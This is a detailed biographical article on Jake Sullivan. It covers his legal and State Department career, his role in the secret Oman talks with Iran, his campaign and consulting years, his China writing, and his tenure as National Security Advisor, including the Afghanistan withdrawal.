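# Jake Sullivan: his career from Yale and the State Department to National Security Advisor and Harvard

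## From Yale to the State Department and the secret Iran talks, 1994–2014

Jake Sullivan (born 28 November 1976) is an American lawyer and foreign-policy official who served as President Joe Biden's National Security Advisor from January 2021 to January 2025 and has taught at Harvard Kennedy School since April 2025. The National Security Advisor is the president's chief aide on foreign and security policy and does not need Senate confirmation. The advisor runs the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body in which departments and agencies work out security policy for the president to decide on. Ten years before he became National Security Advisor, Sullivan directed the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department office that gives the secretary of state longer-range strategic advice. While in that job, he secretly attended the first meeting of a back channel with Iran.

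### Debating, law and the 2008 campaigns

Sullivan grew up in Minneapolis and graduated from Southwest High School there in 1994. He earned a BA in political science and international studies from Yale in 1998, an MPhil in international relations from Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, and a law degree from Yale in 2003. He debated through nearly all of his education. MinnPost (2016) reported that he placed third at the national championship as a Yale undergraduate and was top seed at the world championship while at Oxford.

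According to Harvard Kennedy School, he then clerked for Judge Guido Calabresi of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit and Justice Stephen Breyer of the Supreme Court. A clerk researches the law and drafts for the judge who makes the decision, which is similar to a policy aide's work for a secretary or a president. He then returned home to Minneapolis to practise at the law firm Faegre & Benson, and also taught law at the University of St. Thomas.

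Amy Klobuchar, the Democratic senator from Minnesota, got Sullivan into politics. He became her chief counsel, and she connected him to Hillary Clinton. According to ChinaFile's *Jake Sullivan*, he was deputy policy director in Clinton's 2008 primary campaign and helped her prepare for debates. After Barack Obama won the nomination, Sullivan joined his debate team to do the same work. Asked in a 2015 interview what makes a good debater, he advised spending less effort on the opponent and more on turning to the audience to tell them what is really going on (Thomson and Zhang, 2019, *Recent Challenges and Triumphs in US Foreign Policy*).

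### Clinton's aide and planner

Clinton became secretary of state in 2009 and took Sullivan with her as deputy chief of staff. He travelled with her to nearly all of the 112 countries she visited, according to the Associated Press (AP) profile *Vanishing adviser reappears as Iran policy player* (MPR News, 2013). Clinton's and Obama's staffs had just fought a long primary, but Sullivan remained a reliable contact between her office and the White House even when other staff were feuding, according to *Time* magazine, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Jake Sullivan*.

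On 4 February 2011 he also took over Policy Planning, becoming at 34 its youngest director yet. George Marshall, Truman's secretary of state, had told the office's first director, George Kennan, to "avoid trivia". In a 2018 interview with Kimmage and Rojansky, in *A Kennan for Our Times*, Sullivan discussed how he had tried to follow that instruction. He had wanted the department to take economics seriously as an instrument of security policy, and to give substance to the "pivot" to Asia, which was then mostly a slogan. The Arab revolutions broke out as he arrived and took up much of the rest of his time. He said that long-range planning for them came to mean planning a week or a month ahead.

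Much of what Sullivan described was internal process. The Pentagon had a routine for sending the secretary of defense's decisions and priorities to the rest of the department, but the State Department had no equivalent. An ambassador might know that Clinton cared about women's rights or energy diplomacy but not know what to do about it. Sullivan tried to create a similar routine and to tell Clinton what the embassies were learning.

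The opening to Myanmar is the best documented case of Sullivan's influence, though it is hard to say how much of it was his work. The AP credited him with a leading role in shaping it, along with policy on Libya and Syria. Sullivan describes a smaller role, saying that he worked with Kurt Campbell, the assistant secretary for East Asia, on Clinton's 2011 article "America's Pacific Century", and that his staff then did work to support the opening. Both accounts may be right, since an aide in his position works through the secretary. Clinton flew to Myanmar at the end of 2011, the first secretary of state to do so in more than half a century. The thaw lasted about a decade, until the Myanmar army seized power again in February 2021.

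Sullivan was critical of his own record as a planner. He thought his staff's papers on economic statecraft had aged well but had changed almost nothing because they were "a little too abstract". One proposal was for a development finance institution like those in Germany, Britain and China. The economic agencies resisted some of these ideas, but more often no decision was made because none was urgent. He also blamed his double job, since travelling with Clinton kept drawing him back to immediate business. He was prouder of a set of papers on Cuba, written with the White House aide Ben Rhodes and others, which he said had laid out the road map for restoring relations years before Obama did so.

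Obama's advisers began trying to recruit Sullivan when Clinton made it known that she would leave after one term. He had other plans, including a possible run for Congress in Minnesota. Tom Donilon, then National Security Advisor, told the AP that after a trip to Asia in November 2012 Obama gave him "direct instructions" to keep Sullivan. Sullivan agreed only after personal calls from both Obama and Biden. He stayed at Policy Planning for John Kerry's first two weeks as secretary, and on 26 February 2013 became national security adviser to Vice President Biden. This is a much smaller post than the one he later held, and its staff serves only the vice president. He worked on Latin America and Asia for Biden and sat in on Obama's daily briefings. If he had run for Congress, he would have had to give up that access and the Iran talks he had helped to start.

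### How the Iran channel opened

The dispute with Iran was about uranium enrichment, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium has about one such atom in 140. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and a weapon needs about 90. Iran was enriching some of its uranium to 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds. Removing 135 non-fissile atoms from 140 atoms of natural uranium leaves five, one of them fissile, which is 20 per cent. Removing four more leaves only the fissile atom. Ernest Moniz, the nuclear physicist who was Obama's energy secretary, explained in The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019) that 20 per cent put Iran within months of a bomb. The former American official Stuart Eizenstat gives the fullest account of the secret talks (Eizenstat, in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*), but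 he wrongly calls 20 per cent "weapons grade".

Official negotiations between Iran and the P5+1, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany, were going badly. At Istanbul in January 2011, the Iranians demanded recognition of their right to enrich and an end to all sanctions before they would discuss the nuclear programme at all. Sullivan told Thomson and Zhang that the American and Iranian governments were both comfortable negotiating in this large group, but that it gradually became clear they would resolve the matter only by talking directly. The two countries had no natural way to do so because they had cut off relations after the 1979 revolution and the storming of the American embassy.

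Sultan Qaboos of Oman offered a channel to Tehran. He was on good terms with both sides, and his envoys had got three American hikers out of Iranian prisons in 2010 and 2011. Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, dealt with the sultan's emissary Salem al-Ismaily over the hikers and became convinced that Oman could bring in Iranians who spoke for their leaders. He pressed Obama and Clinton to open the channel. "Hillary and company were skeptical," he recalled in an article archived by News Sniffer, while Obama was interested enough to telephone the sultan twice. According to a column in Jewish World Review that cites the reporter Mark Landler, Kerry may also have passed word to Tehran that a deal could leave Iran some enrichment, though he had no authority at the time to speak for the administration.

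Accounts differ on when the channel began. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Timeline of the negotiations* (2013) starts with the hikers' arrest in July 2009. According to Informed Comment (2015), Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister until 2013, said the secret talks began at least two years before Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013. Al-Monitor, which broke several parts of the story, reported that Sullivan and the NSC's Puneet Talwar attended "preparatory" meetings in 2011 and 2012. Sullivan dates the first discussion to the summer of 2012. The accounts disagree partly about which contacts count as the start of the channel. There were messages about prisoners in 2009, working-level contacts about logistics in 2011, and a meeting on the nuclear question in July 2012. It is still unclear whether Sullivan met any Iranians before that July.

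### Muscat, July 2012 and March 2013

While travelling with Clinton in July 2012, Sullivan slipped away in Paris and took a commercial flight to Muscat, according to his interview in the Obama Presidency Oral History's *Oman*. Talwar went too. The meeting was slow because every statement had to be interpreted, and it failed because the two sides disagreed about uranium enrichment. The Iranians held that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them the right to enrich for peaceful purposes. The Americans answered that Iran could import enriched uranium but not make it. The treaty protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment, so each side could read it its own way. Iran had lost its foreign supply after the revolution and did not want to depend on foreign suppliers again.

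Sullivan joined Clinton in a large yurt in Mongolia and had to tell her in guarded language that the two sides were far apart. She decided to continue the talks.

After the failure, the Americans had to decide whether to keep demanding zero enrichment. That would offer stronger protection if Iran accepted it, but there was no sign that it would, and the other five powers were already prepared to allow some enrichment. Obama thought air strikes would set the programme back three years at most and push it underground. According to Eizenstat, Biden saw the options as bombing Iran, living with an Iranian bomb, or accepting limited enrichment. Obama chose the last. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that the president was sure no agreement was possible without it, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden CIA pick led secret ‘back channel’ negotiations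 for Iran deal*.

Burns, a career diplomat who had met Iranian negotiators in 2008 and 2009, led the next delegation. Sullivan, days into his job with Biden, went as what Burns called his "alter ego". According to Al-Monitor, the two flew from Washington to Muscat, where Talwar and the arms-control adviser Robert Einhorn joined them at a beach-front villa after official talks in Almaty. Burns dates the trip to early March 2013, and the AP dates it to the middle of the month.

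By then, Burns said in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), sanctions had halved Iran's oil exports and its currency had lost half its value. He told the Iranians that Washington could accept limited enrichment and did not seek to overthrow their government, provided they took serious steps to show that the programme was peaceful. Ali Asghar Khaji, who led the Iranian side, answered harshly. He objected to talk of carrots and sticks ("Iranians are not donkeys!") and wanted the United States to recognise enrichment as a right. Burns refused because a right is much harder to limit than a concession. The Americans still left with some hope, since the two sides had at least argued about policy.

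### From Rouhani's election to Geneva

Burns thought the Iranians he met that spring had authority only to explore. This changed after June 2013, when Rouhani won the presidency on a promise to get sanctions eased. By Salehi's account, Rouhani could hardly believe how far the secret contacts had already gone. Rouhani and Obama exchanged letters in August, and Iran sent two experienced, English-speaking diplomats to the channel, Abbas Araghchi and Majid Takht-Ravanchi. Sullivan has said that the Iranians became serious only at this point. The dates fit his account, since the second meeting came eight months after the first and four more followed in about three months.

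Burns and Sullivan led the American side at all four meetings, by the AP's count in MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). Two took place before or around the UN General Assembly in September and two in October. Wendy Sherman, who ran the American side of the official talks, joined the last one. Burns and Sullivan often met alone with Araghchi and Takht-Ravanchi while the experts worked through inspections and sanctions elsewhere.

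The American plan had two phases. An interim agreement would freeze the programme and hold off new sanctions, which would relieve the time pressure on everyone. A longer negotiation would then cover reducing the stockpile, lifting sanctions and making inspections permanent. Burns thought the two sides trusted each other too little to reach a full agreement in one step, and that an interim deal would let each government see whether the other kept its word. The Iranians quickly accepted the plan.

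Money was harder to agree on. Iran wanted $18 billion of its frozen oil revenue in return for the first phase, and the Americans offered at most $4 billion. The final agreement set the figure at $4.2 billion. Including other sanctions relief, the AP valued the whole package at about $7 billion. The Iranians also doubted that Obama could deliver, since Congress controlled many of the sanctions. Burns assured them that the United States would scrupulously keep its commitments, but he could speak only for the Obama administration, and the Iranians' concern proved justified.

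The negotiators had a draft within two days in October, and Sherman proposed folding the channel into the official talks. Her P5+1 colleagues were annoyed to learn of the channel but agreed. They then toughened the text, and Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, told Kerry he doubted Tehran would accept it. Burns and Sullivan came to Geneva in November to help finish the agreement. The State Department still kept them partly hidden, leaving their names off the delegation list and putting them in a separate hotel. They reached the meetings by service elevator after the photographers had gone.

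The Joint Plan of Action followed at about four in the morning on 24 November 2013. For six months Iran would stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, dispose of its existing stock at that level, and admit inspectors daily to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. It continued enriching to a few per cent. The negotiators worded the text on the "right" to enrich so that both governments could claim they had not given way.

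Sherman later told the Harvard Gazette that the Oman channel had led to this agreement. Burns led most of the detailed bargaining, but Sullivan had attended the July 2012 talks, when the channel had produced little, and every later secret meeting the AP counted.

### The case for secrecy, and the price

Burns said that after nearly 35 years without sustained contact, talks begun in public would probably have made no progress, and he added in his memoir that opponents in both capitals would have stopped them early. The Iranians seem to have wanted secrecy too, since they had avoided separate meetings with the Americans at Almaty for fear that word would get out. Sullivan told Harvard Kennedy School that hiding the talks from the press and the world was the most effective way to make progress, though everyone knew that allies would eventually have to see the result.

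Those allies learned of the talks very late. Obama told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on 30 September 2013, and the other negotiating powers heard in the following days. He mentioned only the summer meetings and left out March, on the principle that allies needed to know only about substantive talks. If Burns had already offered limited enrichment in March, as Eizenstat writes, that meeting seems to have been substantive too. The White House and State Department had also disputed parts of the AP's account when its reporters first heard about the March trip. Netanyahu called Rouhani a "wolf in sheep's clothing" at the United Nations on 1 October and later called the emerging agreement the deal of the century for Iran. France balked at a draft in early November. Burns had expected some of this, and wrote that secrecy would feed "stab-in-the-back criticisms", particularly from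 the Israelis, Saudis and Emiratis.

An earlier briefing probably would not have helped much with Netanyahu, who objected to the substance of the agreement because it let Iran keep enriching uranium. It might have helped with the French, whose complaint was partly about being presented with a text.

In Congress, senators of both parties pushed for new sanctions that would have broken the interim terms. Critics also argued that Iran would spend any money it recovered on the Assad government in Syria and on Hezbollah in Lebanon. Burns did not really deny this, saying in NPR's *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (2015) that he expected Iran to keep threatening American interests in the region, but that it would be more dangerous with a bomb or an uninspected programme. He had a better answer to those who had predicted that Iran would cheat and sanctions would collapse,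 saying that neither happened over the next year and a half.

Sullivan left Biden's office in August 2014 to teach at Yale Law School but stayed on the Iran delegation as a senior adviser. He spent 27 straight days in Vienna in the summer of 2015, when the six powers and Iran concluded the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

President Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent, and in June 2025 Trump had three Iranian nuclear sites bombed. Central Florida Public Media's *Former National Security adviser on the nuclear talks* (2026) reported that American envoys were in Oman again in February 2026 for talks with Araghchi, who was by then foreign minister. War followed, and American service members were among the dead by July, when Fadel interviewed Sullivan for *Former national security adviser on the escalating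 strikes* (2026).

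## The 2016 campaign and the years out of government, 2014–2020

Sullivan had been teaching at Yale Law School for less than a year when he joined Hillary Clinton's second presidential campaign, in 2015, as senior policy adviser. A senior policy adviser turns the candidate's goals into proposals detailed enough to publish. The job includes finding outside experts, estimating each plan's cost, looking for weaknesses in rivals' plans and preparing the candidate to defend her own.

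Nearly all of Sullivan's work in government had been on foreign policy, but Ballotpedia credits him with shaping both foreign and domestic policy for Clinton. Sullivan (2018), in *The New Old Democrats*, described work ranging from taxes to bank regulation. On her first trip to New Hampshire as a candidate, Clinton met people whose families had been damaged by opioid addiction, a subject the campaign had not considered, and she called Sullivan from the car to tell him to work on it. One of Sullivan's own ideas concerned rents, the extra profit a company can take when it has no real competitors. "Rents!" was written across half of a whiteboard in the policy office, but he never found a way to make voters care about the subject.

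In October 2016 WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from John Podesta, the campaign chairman, and Sullivan appears in many of them. In one he asked whether it was "realistic" to run the country entirely on clean energy by 2050, as Martin O'Malley, a rival for the nomination, had proposed. This was an ordinary question for a policy adviser, but Sullivan later decided that the campaign had relied too much on such questions.

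According to one account of the campaign, Sullivan was the only senior aide who kept urging Clinton to spend more time in the Midwestern swing states. She lost the election after losing Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by fewer than 80,000 votes combined. It is unclear whether following his advice would have changed the result, since she campaigned heavily in Pennsylvania and lost there too. Sullivan later said he felt "a keen sense of responsibility" for the defeat.

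In March 2022 Donald Trump sued Clinton, Sullivan and many others, alleging that they had conspired to invent the story of collusion between his 2016 campaign and Russia. A federal judge dismissed the suit that September and in January 2023 ordered Trump and his lawyer to pay nearly $1 million in sanctions, according to JURIST's *Federal judge hands Trump nearly $1M in sanctions over political litigation claims* (2023). An appeals court unanimously upheld both rulings in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Loses Bid to Revive ‘Frivolous’ Suit Against Clinton* (2025).

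### What he took from the defeat

In *The New Old Democrats*, Sullivan admitted that he had grown up on the centrist politics of the 1980s and 1990s, then lost touch with his own country while spending years learning about others. He thought the campaign had been wrong to answer Bernie Sanders, Clinton's main rival for the nomination, by saying that his numbers did not add up. "Instead of aspiration, we gave people arithmetic," he wrote. His own objection was that Sanders's plans suited the economy of the 1970s and had little to offer contractors or people who had lost their jobs to technology.

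In the essay, Sullivan argued that the whole electorate, not just the Democratic Party, was moving towards more active government. In 1971 the Senate had passed a national child-care programme by nearly four to one, before Richard Nixon vetoed it. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, even Democratic presidents trimmed their plans to fit a public that distrusted government. Sullivan believed the 2008 financial crisis had ended that period, with some delay. He cited a January 2018 poll in which 58 per cent of voters wanted government to do more and 38 per cent thought it did too much, down from 62 per cent in 1995. He conceded that some of the change came from Republicans who were more comfortable with government when their own party ran it, which makes the poll weaker evidence of a lasting shift.

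His proposals went well beyond Clinton's 2016 platform. He wanted health insurance and other benefits to follow workers from job to job, and he preferred publicly funded retraining at any age to free college. He also wanted to tax the investment gains of the wealthy every year. Under existing law, investors owe no tax on a share's gains until they sell it, and none at all if they hold it until death. Sullivan estimated that closing this gap would raise more than $1 trillion over ten years. He admitted that he did not know how to make service jobs pay a middle-class wage.

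One premise of this domestic policy work also concerned foreign policy, his old field. Sullivan had come to think that government choices had largely caused the damage people blamed on globalisation. Trade negotiators and diplomats had made some of those choices.

### A foreign policy for the middle class

In late 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank where Sullivan was a fellow, set up a task force to examine those choices. His official biography says he helped conceive and design it. Its guiding idea was that foreign and trade policies should be judged by their effects on ordinary American households.

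*Making U.S. Foreign Policy Work Better for the Middle Class* (Ahmed, Cutler and colleagues, 2020), the final report, has eleven authors, including Sullivan. Wendy Cutler had negotiated trade agreements for three decades. David Gordon had held Sullivan's old job at Policy Planning under Condoleezza Rice, and Daniel Price had run trade policy in George W. Bush's White House. They agreed that none of them had properly tested the usual assumptions about how foreign policy affected the middle class while they were in government.

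To test them, the task force worked with university researchers in three states, holding interviews and focus groups with hundreds of people, including local officials, small-business owners, union representatives and middle-income workers. Colorado represented the newer economy and defence spending, Nebraska farming, and Ohio manufacturing. The studies came out between December 2018 and May 2020. The choice of states corrected for Washington's habit of listening to the big coastal cities, but it left those cities' middle class out of the interviews. The task force also chose Ohio as a political bellwether because every candidate who had carried it since 1964 had won the presidency, though Trump carried it in November 2020 and lost the election.

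The researchers counted a family of three as middle class if it earned between about $48,500 and $145,500 in 2018. People in all three states complained that the costs of health care, housing, education and child care were rising faster than their pay. This was consistent with national figures, which showed that the median income of middle-income households grew by about 40 per cent between 1970 and 2000, but by less than 10 per cent over the next two decades. Ahmed and colleagues thought domestic policy and long-term economic change explained most of this, but they held that opening trade with China had "almost certainly" contributed to the fall in factory jobs from 17.2 million in October 2000 to 11.6 million a decade later.

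The report blamed the way Washington divided the work. The Pentagon and State Department handled security and assumed that someone else was looking after wages, while the economic departments pursued growth and assumed that it would reach everyone. The report recommended coordinating security and economic policy, and pairing trade agreements with large public investment at home, including help for places that lost industries. It advised against wars for regime change and against sudden defence cuts, since many towns depend on military spending. It also warned that most Americans would not support a new Cold War with China or a worldwide struggle between democracies and autocracies.

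The idea is hard to apply because the middle class has no single interest for a foreign policy to serve. A tariff may protect a middle-class steelworker in Ohio but lose a middle-class farmer in Nebraska his Chinese customers. Free-traders can add that judging policy by its effect on the middle class will favour protection in practice, because workers notice when they lose their jobs to imports, while shoppers hardly notice what they save. The report's figures support this. Middle-income households spent 5.9 per cent of their budgets on clothing in 1985 and 2.9 per cent in 2019, partly thanks to imports, but the report notes that people no longer see much benefit from trade.

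Ahmed and colleagues had a fair answer to the charge of protectionism. They wanted to keep trade open, pointed out that most middle-class households now live on service jobs, and cited a February 2020 poll in which 79 per cent of Americans called trade an opportunity. In a note, they warned that this may have been a peak, since support for trade falls when unemployment rises. They had less to offer on the conflict between the steelworker and the farmer. They acknowledged such trade-offs and asked officials to weigh them with the middle class in mind, but gave no rule for deciding who should lose.

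### Competing with China

Sullivan's other major piece of writing from these years, *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019), was about China. He wrote it with Kurt Campbell, who had worked with him on Asia policy at the State Department. They tried to say what the United States should want from a rivalry that both parties had by then accepted.

For four decades American governments had followed a policy of engagement, drawing China into trade and diplomacy partly in the hope of changing it. The United States had granted China normal trading terms and backed its entry into the World Trade Organization. China used the access to grow rich, while keeping barriers around its own market and stealing foreign technology. The Communist Party adapted and kept control. Campbell and Sullivan concluded that the basic mistake was to think American policy could transform China.

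Campbell and Sullivan thought the new hawks were about to repeat the mistake of expecting China to change. Containment of the Soviet Union had rested on George Kennan's prediction that the Soviet system would decay from within, and they saw no good reason to expect the same of China. No American adversary in the previous century had reached 60 per cent of US economic output, and China had passed that mark in 2014. It was also the largest trading partner of more than two-thirds of the world's countries, so few would join a bloc against it. Campbell and Sullivan also rejected a "grand bargain" that would give China a sphere of influence in Asia, because it would betray allies in return for unenforceable promises.

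That left coexistence, which they defined as treating competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". The United States would stop trying to restore its military dominance in the western Pacific and aim to deter attacks on its allies, using missiles and unmanned craft more than aircraft carriers. The two militaries would also agree on rules for avoiding accidents at sea, as Washington and Moscow had done in 1972. In trade, a group of market democracies would set common standards and offer China full access only if it met them. Washington would offer to cooperate on climate change and pandemics, but would compete first and refuse to make concessions elsewhere in return for China's help.

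Campbell and Sullivan wanted to restrict trade only in technology critical to national security or human rights, and only after consulting industry and allies. They warned that excessive limits would push other countries closer to China. Sullivan later had to decide where to set those limits as National Security Advisor.

The essay is more persuasive about what would fail than about why coexistence would work. Its plan requires Beijing to accept a large American military presence near China's coast indefinitely. The essay acknowledges that China would have a say in this, and relies on deterrence and China's need for open sea lanes to persuade it.

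### Teaching and paid advice

Sullivan wrote all this while holding several jobs at once. He taught at Yale, Dartmouth and the University of New Hampshire, where his course for public-policy students was called "Policy Across Borders". He also co-founded National Security Action, an advocacy group, and co-chaired its advisory board. Two companies paid him for advice. Sullivan (2021), in *Public Financial Disclosure Report*, listed the following income for 2020 and the first weeks of 2021, along with some smaller fees and his pay from Biden's transition:

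| Paid by | Role | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro Advisory Partners | Senior adviser and partner | March 2017 – June 2020 | $138,000 |
| Yale | Lecturer | From January 2017 | $80,000 |
| Dartmouth | Fellow | January 2019 – June 2020 | $80,000 |
| Biden campaign | Senior policy adviser | June – November 2020 | $72,412 |
| Microsoft | Member of advisory council | May 2017 – May 2020 | $45,000 |
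| Carnegie Endowment | Senior fellow | From March 2017 | $16,664 |
| University of New Hampshire | Faculty member | January 2018 – May 2020 | $12,000 |

The two companies together paid him $183,000, slightly more than the three universities did. Macro Advisory Partners, a London consultancy founded by former British spy chiefs, sells advice on politics and markets. Sullivan's clients there included Uber, Mastercard, Lego, Bank of America's securities arm and Standard Chartered.

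Jonathan Guyer, a journalist at *The American Prospect*, found that Sullivan had left the consultancy out of his biographies at Yale, Dartmouth and Carnegie and out of the notes on his published articles. Readers of his views on trade and technology therefore could not know that he also advised multinational companies. Disclosure rules required him to name only clients from the previous two years, so his earlier ones remain unknown. Sullivan was with the firm for more than three years, but a White House spokesperson replied that he had consulted "briefly" and part-time and had spent most of his adult life in public service and academia.

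The Uber work is the hardest to reconcile with his writing. Uber did not want California to classify its drivers as employees, and Sullivan spoke to union leaders on its behalf. The White House told Guyer that Sullivan had asked the unions what they wanted, to see whether a deal was possible. In *The New Old Democrats* he had argued that someone working through a mobile platform deserves the same protections as someone in a factory. He had left open how to deliver them, so a deal that gave drivers benefits without employee status might have satisfied him. But he was exploring that deal for the company, which had an interest in keeping the benefits small.

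An unnamed adviser to the Biden campaign told Guyer in 2020 that Sullivan's consulting should disqualify him from office, and called him a tool of "hedge funds and mining companies". The clients Sullivan later disclosed included no hedge funds or mining companies, but the list does not cover his first years at the firm.

Sullivan's ties to Microsoft raised a more specific problem. In early 2021, less than a year after leaving the company's advisory council, he was in the White House overseeing the government's work on a hack of its Exchange email software. His disclosure also listed between $50,000 and $100,000 of Microsoft stock, held in a trust. According to Fox Business' *Biden White House's ties to Big Tech are detailed in new disclosures* (2021), a White House official said that Sullivan's deputy Anne Neuberger was leading the National Security Council's response, and that Sullivan had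 no contact with Microsoft and took no part in decisions directly affecting it. The official said he would sell all his shares and stay out of matters involving his former consulting clients. Microsoft said that its council drew advisers from across the political spectrum. Selling the shares would end his financial stake in Microsoft, but the security consequences of a hack are harder to separate from the interests of the company whose software was hacked.

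### Biden's campaign and the appointment

Sullivan joined Biden's presidential campaign as a senior policy adviser in June 2020. According to his disclosure, he left Macro Advisory Partners the same month. Guyer says he left in July and that his departure followed questions from the magazine. The campaign said only that Sullivan had stopped taking pay from the firm once his new role became public. The Carnegie report came out that September, and Biden later adopted "foreign policy for the middle class" as a theme.

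On 23 November 2020, President-elect Biden announced that Sullivan would be his National Security Advisor. Sullivan became the youngest person to hold the post in almost 60 years, according to *Foreign Policy*. Senators had no confirmation hearing at which to ask about his clients, and the White House released his disclosure only in March 2021, two months after he started work.

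## National Security Advisor: Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza, 2021–2025

Sullivan became National Security Advisor on 20 January 2021. His deputy was Jon Finer, who had been John Kerry's chief of staff at the State Department. Sullivan named his early priorities as the COVID-19 pandemic, relations with China, making public health a permanent part of the NSC's work, and repairing alliances he thought Trump had damaged. He also hoped to put the foreign policy for the middle class into practice. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza took up much of the next four years.

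### How a question reaches the president

The president chairs the National Security Council. By law its other members are the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, while the country's top military officer and the director of national intelligence attend as advisers. Most of the work happens in three layers of committees below the council, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022).

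If Ukraine asked for a long-range missile, an interagency policy committee of assistant secretaries, led by a member of the NSC staff, would work out how many the army could spare, how long training would take and how Moscow might react. The Deputies Committee, which Finer convened, would settle what it could. Sullivan would take any remaining disagreement to the Principals Committee, made up mostly of cabinet members, and then to Biden for a decision.

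The national security advisor runs the meetings at which cabinet members argue, and reports their arguments to the president. The president also wants the advisor's own opinion. An advisor who pushes hard for one option may make the secretaries doubt that he is presenting theirs fairly, but one who holds back denies the president the advice of someone who has heard every side. Brent Scowcroft, who served Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush, is the usual model of the neutral broker, while Henry Kissinger made much of the policy himself.

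The job has also grown. The NSC staff went from about 50 in the early 1990s to several hundred in later administrations. In 2016, Congress limited the policy staff to 200. Critics complain that junior White House aides now micromanage the departments.

National security advisors do not routinely testify to Congress, and the public cannot request Biden's presidential records until five years after he left office. As a result, there is much more evidence of what Biden decided and how Sullivan defended it than of what Sullivan recommended.

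### Afghanistan: the decision to leave

In February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban at Doha to withdraw all American troops by May 2021. Only 2,500 were left when Biden took office. He could withdraw them roughly on schedule, keep a small force and risk renewed Taliban attacks on it, or send more troops. Generals Mark Milley and Kenneth McKenzie later told Congress they had favoured keeping about 2,500.

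Sullivan's staff ran a ten-week review of US options in Afghanistan. A State Department official testified that the review had examined the consequences of both keeping and withdrawing troops, according to McCaul (2024), the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 14 April 2021 Biden announced that all US troops would leave by 11 September, a date he later moved up to 31 August.

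Sullivan defended the withdrawal from Afghanistan in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) on 17 August, two days after Kabul fell. He said Afghan government forces had been losing ground even with 15,000 Americans in the country, so stopping the Taliban would have taken several times the force Biden inherited, and Americans would have died. This is a good argument against the idea that 2,500 troops could have kept Afghanistan peaceful, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that a small force, with aircraft and maintenance contractors, could have kept the government in Kabul alive for longer.

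### The evacuation from Kabul

After Biden decided to withdraw, the hardest question was when to start evacuating Afghans who had worked for the United States. Starting early would get more of them to safety, but it would also signal to Afghan soldiers and officials that Washington expected their government to fall, which might make it fall sooner. Sullivan said that the Afghan government and its supporters, including many people who later wanted to leave, had made a "passionate case" against a mass evacuation. The administration sped up special visas for Afghans who had worked with Americans but held off on a larger evacuation. "This was a considered judgment," Sullivan said, while admitting that it had not saved the government.

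Biden met his senior advisers on the evening of Wednesday 11 August and ordered troops in the next morning, about 3,000 at first and then about 6,000. The Taliban entered Kabul that Sunday. Crowds overran the airport, and American officials had to negotiate access to it with the Taliban, whom the United States had fought for twenty years. By 23 August they were talking to the Taliban daily through political and security channels, according to the White House transcript of Sullivan's briefing that day. On 26 August a suicide bomber at the airport's Abbey Gate killed 13 American service members and more than 170 Afghan civilians. The airlift evacuated about 125,000 people in a little over two weeks, including nearly 6,000 American citizens.

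Brett Bruen, who had worked in Obama's White House, called for Biden to dismiss Sullivan, but Biden kept him. Sullivan had told reporters that he and the other senior officials collectively took responsibility for every decision, but he also said that the United States could not give the Afghan army the will to fight. The special inspector general for Afghanistan gave six reasons for the collapse, including that the Afghan government had not believed the Americans would actually leave (Myers (2022), in *Afghan government didn’t think US would actually leave, report finds*). If so, delaying the evacuation to show confidence in Kabul may have helped sustain that mistaken belief.

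### What the reviews found

At the 17 August briefing Sullivan had also said that in such a situation one should "plan for all contingencies", and added, "We did that." The State Department's *After Action Review on Afghanistan* (2022) supports only part of this. The military had planned for an evacuation for some time, and Biden had placed battalions in the region before Kabul fell. But the review found that under both Trump and Biden senior officials gave too little thought to worst cases and how fast they might arrive. When the airlift began, they had not clearly decided which Afghans to take or where to take them. Handing over Bagram Air Base had left Kabul's airport as the only way out, and officials had held back some preparation for fear of signalling a loss of confidence.

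Parts of the review also favour Sullivan. It criticised the Trump administration for leaving a large visa backlog and no plan for Afghans at risk, and it credited Biden's officials with starting to reduce the backlog. On 17 August, a reporter asked Sullivan about warnings that Kabul could fall within weeks, and he said he was not familiar with the assessments the reporter described. According to the review, most estimates almost until the city fell were that it would hold for weeks or months.

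The review covers only the State Department, not Sullivan's staff. McCaul's letter, though partisan, provides some evidence about the staff's role from named witnesses. Brian McKeon, a former deputy secretary of state, testified that departments decided together which Afghans to evacuate, in a process the NSC led. Zalmay Khalilzad, the envoy who had negotiated with the Taliban, called the evacuation an "NSC-centric period". McCaul treated this as evidence that the NSC had usurped the departments' work, but coordinating departments is the NSC staff's job. The more serious problem is that the process had not settled who would be evacuated.

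The House Foreign Affairs Committee's final report (2024) quoted Sullivan's line about contingencies and argued that the public had never received a full account. It called Sullivan and the NSC the main source of a "misinformation campaign" during the evacuation, according to CBS News' *GOP-led House committee accuses Biden administration of misleading the public*. The White House called the report partisan and "cherry-picked" (Axios' *House Foreign Affairs Committee releases sweeping Afghanistan report* (2024)). Democrats on the committee published 60 pages of their own and wanted the independent Afghanistan War Commission to handle the matter (NOTUS's *House Republicans Put Biden at the Center of Their Afghanistan Withdrawal Report*).

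The new deadline for the commission's final report is August 2027, according to *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026). The Pentagon under Trump opened another review, and its panel was still drafting conclusions in April 2026, according to KabulNow (2026).

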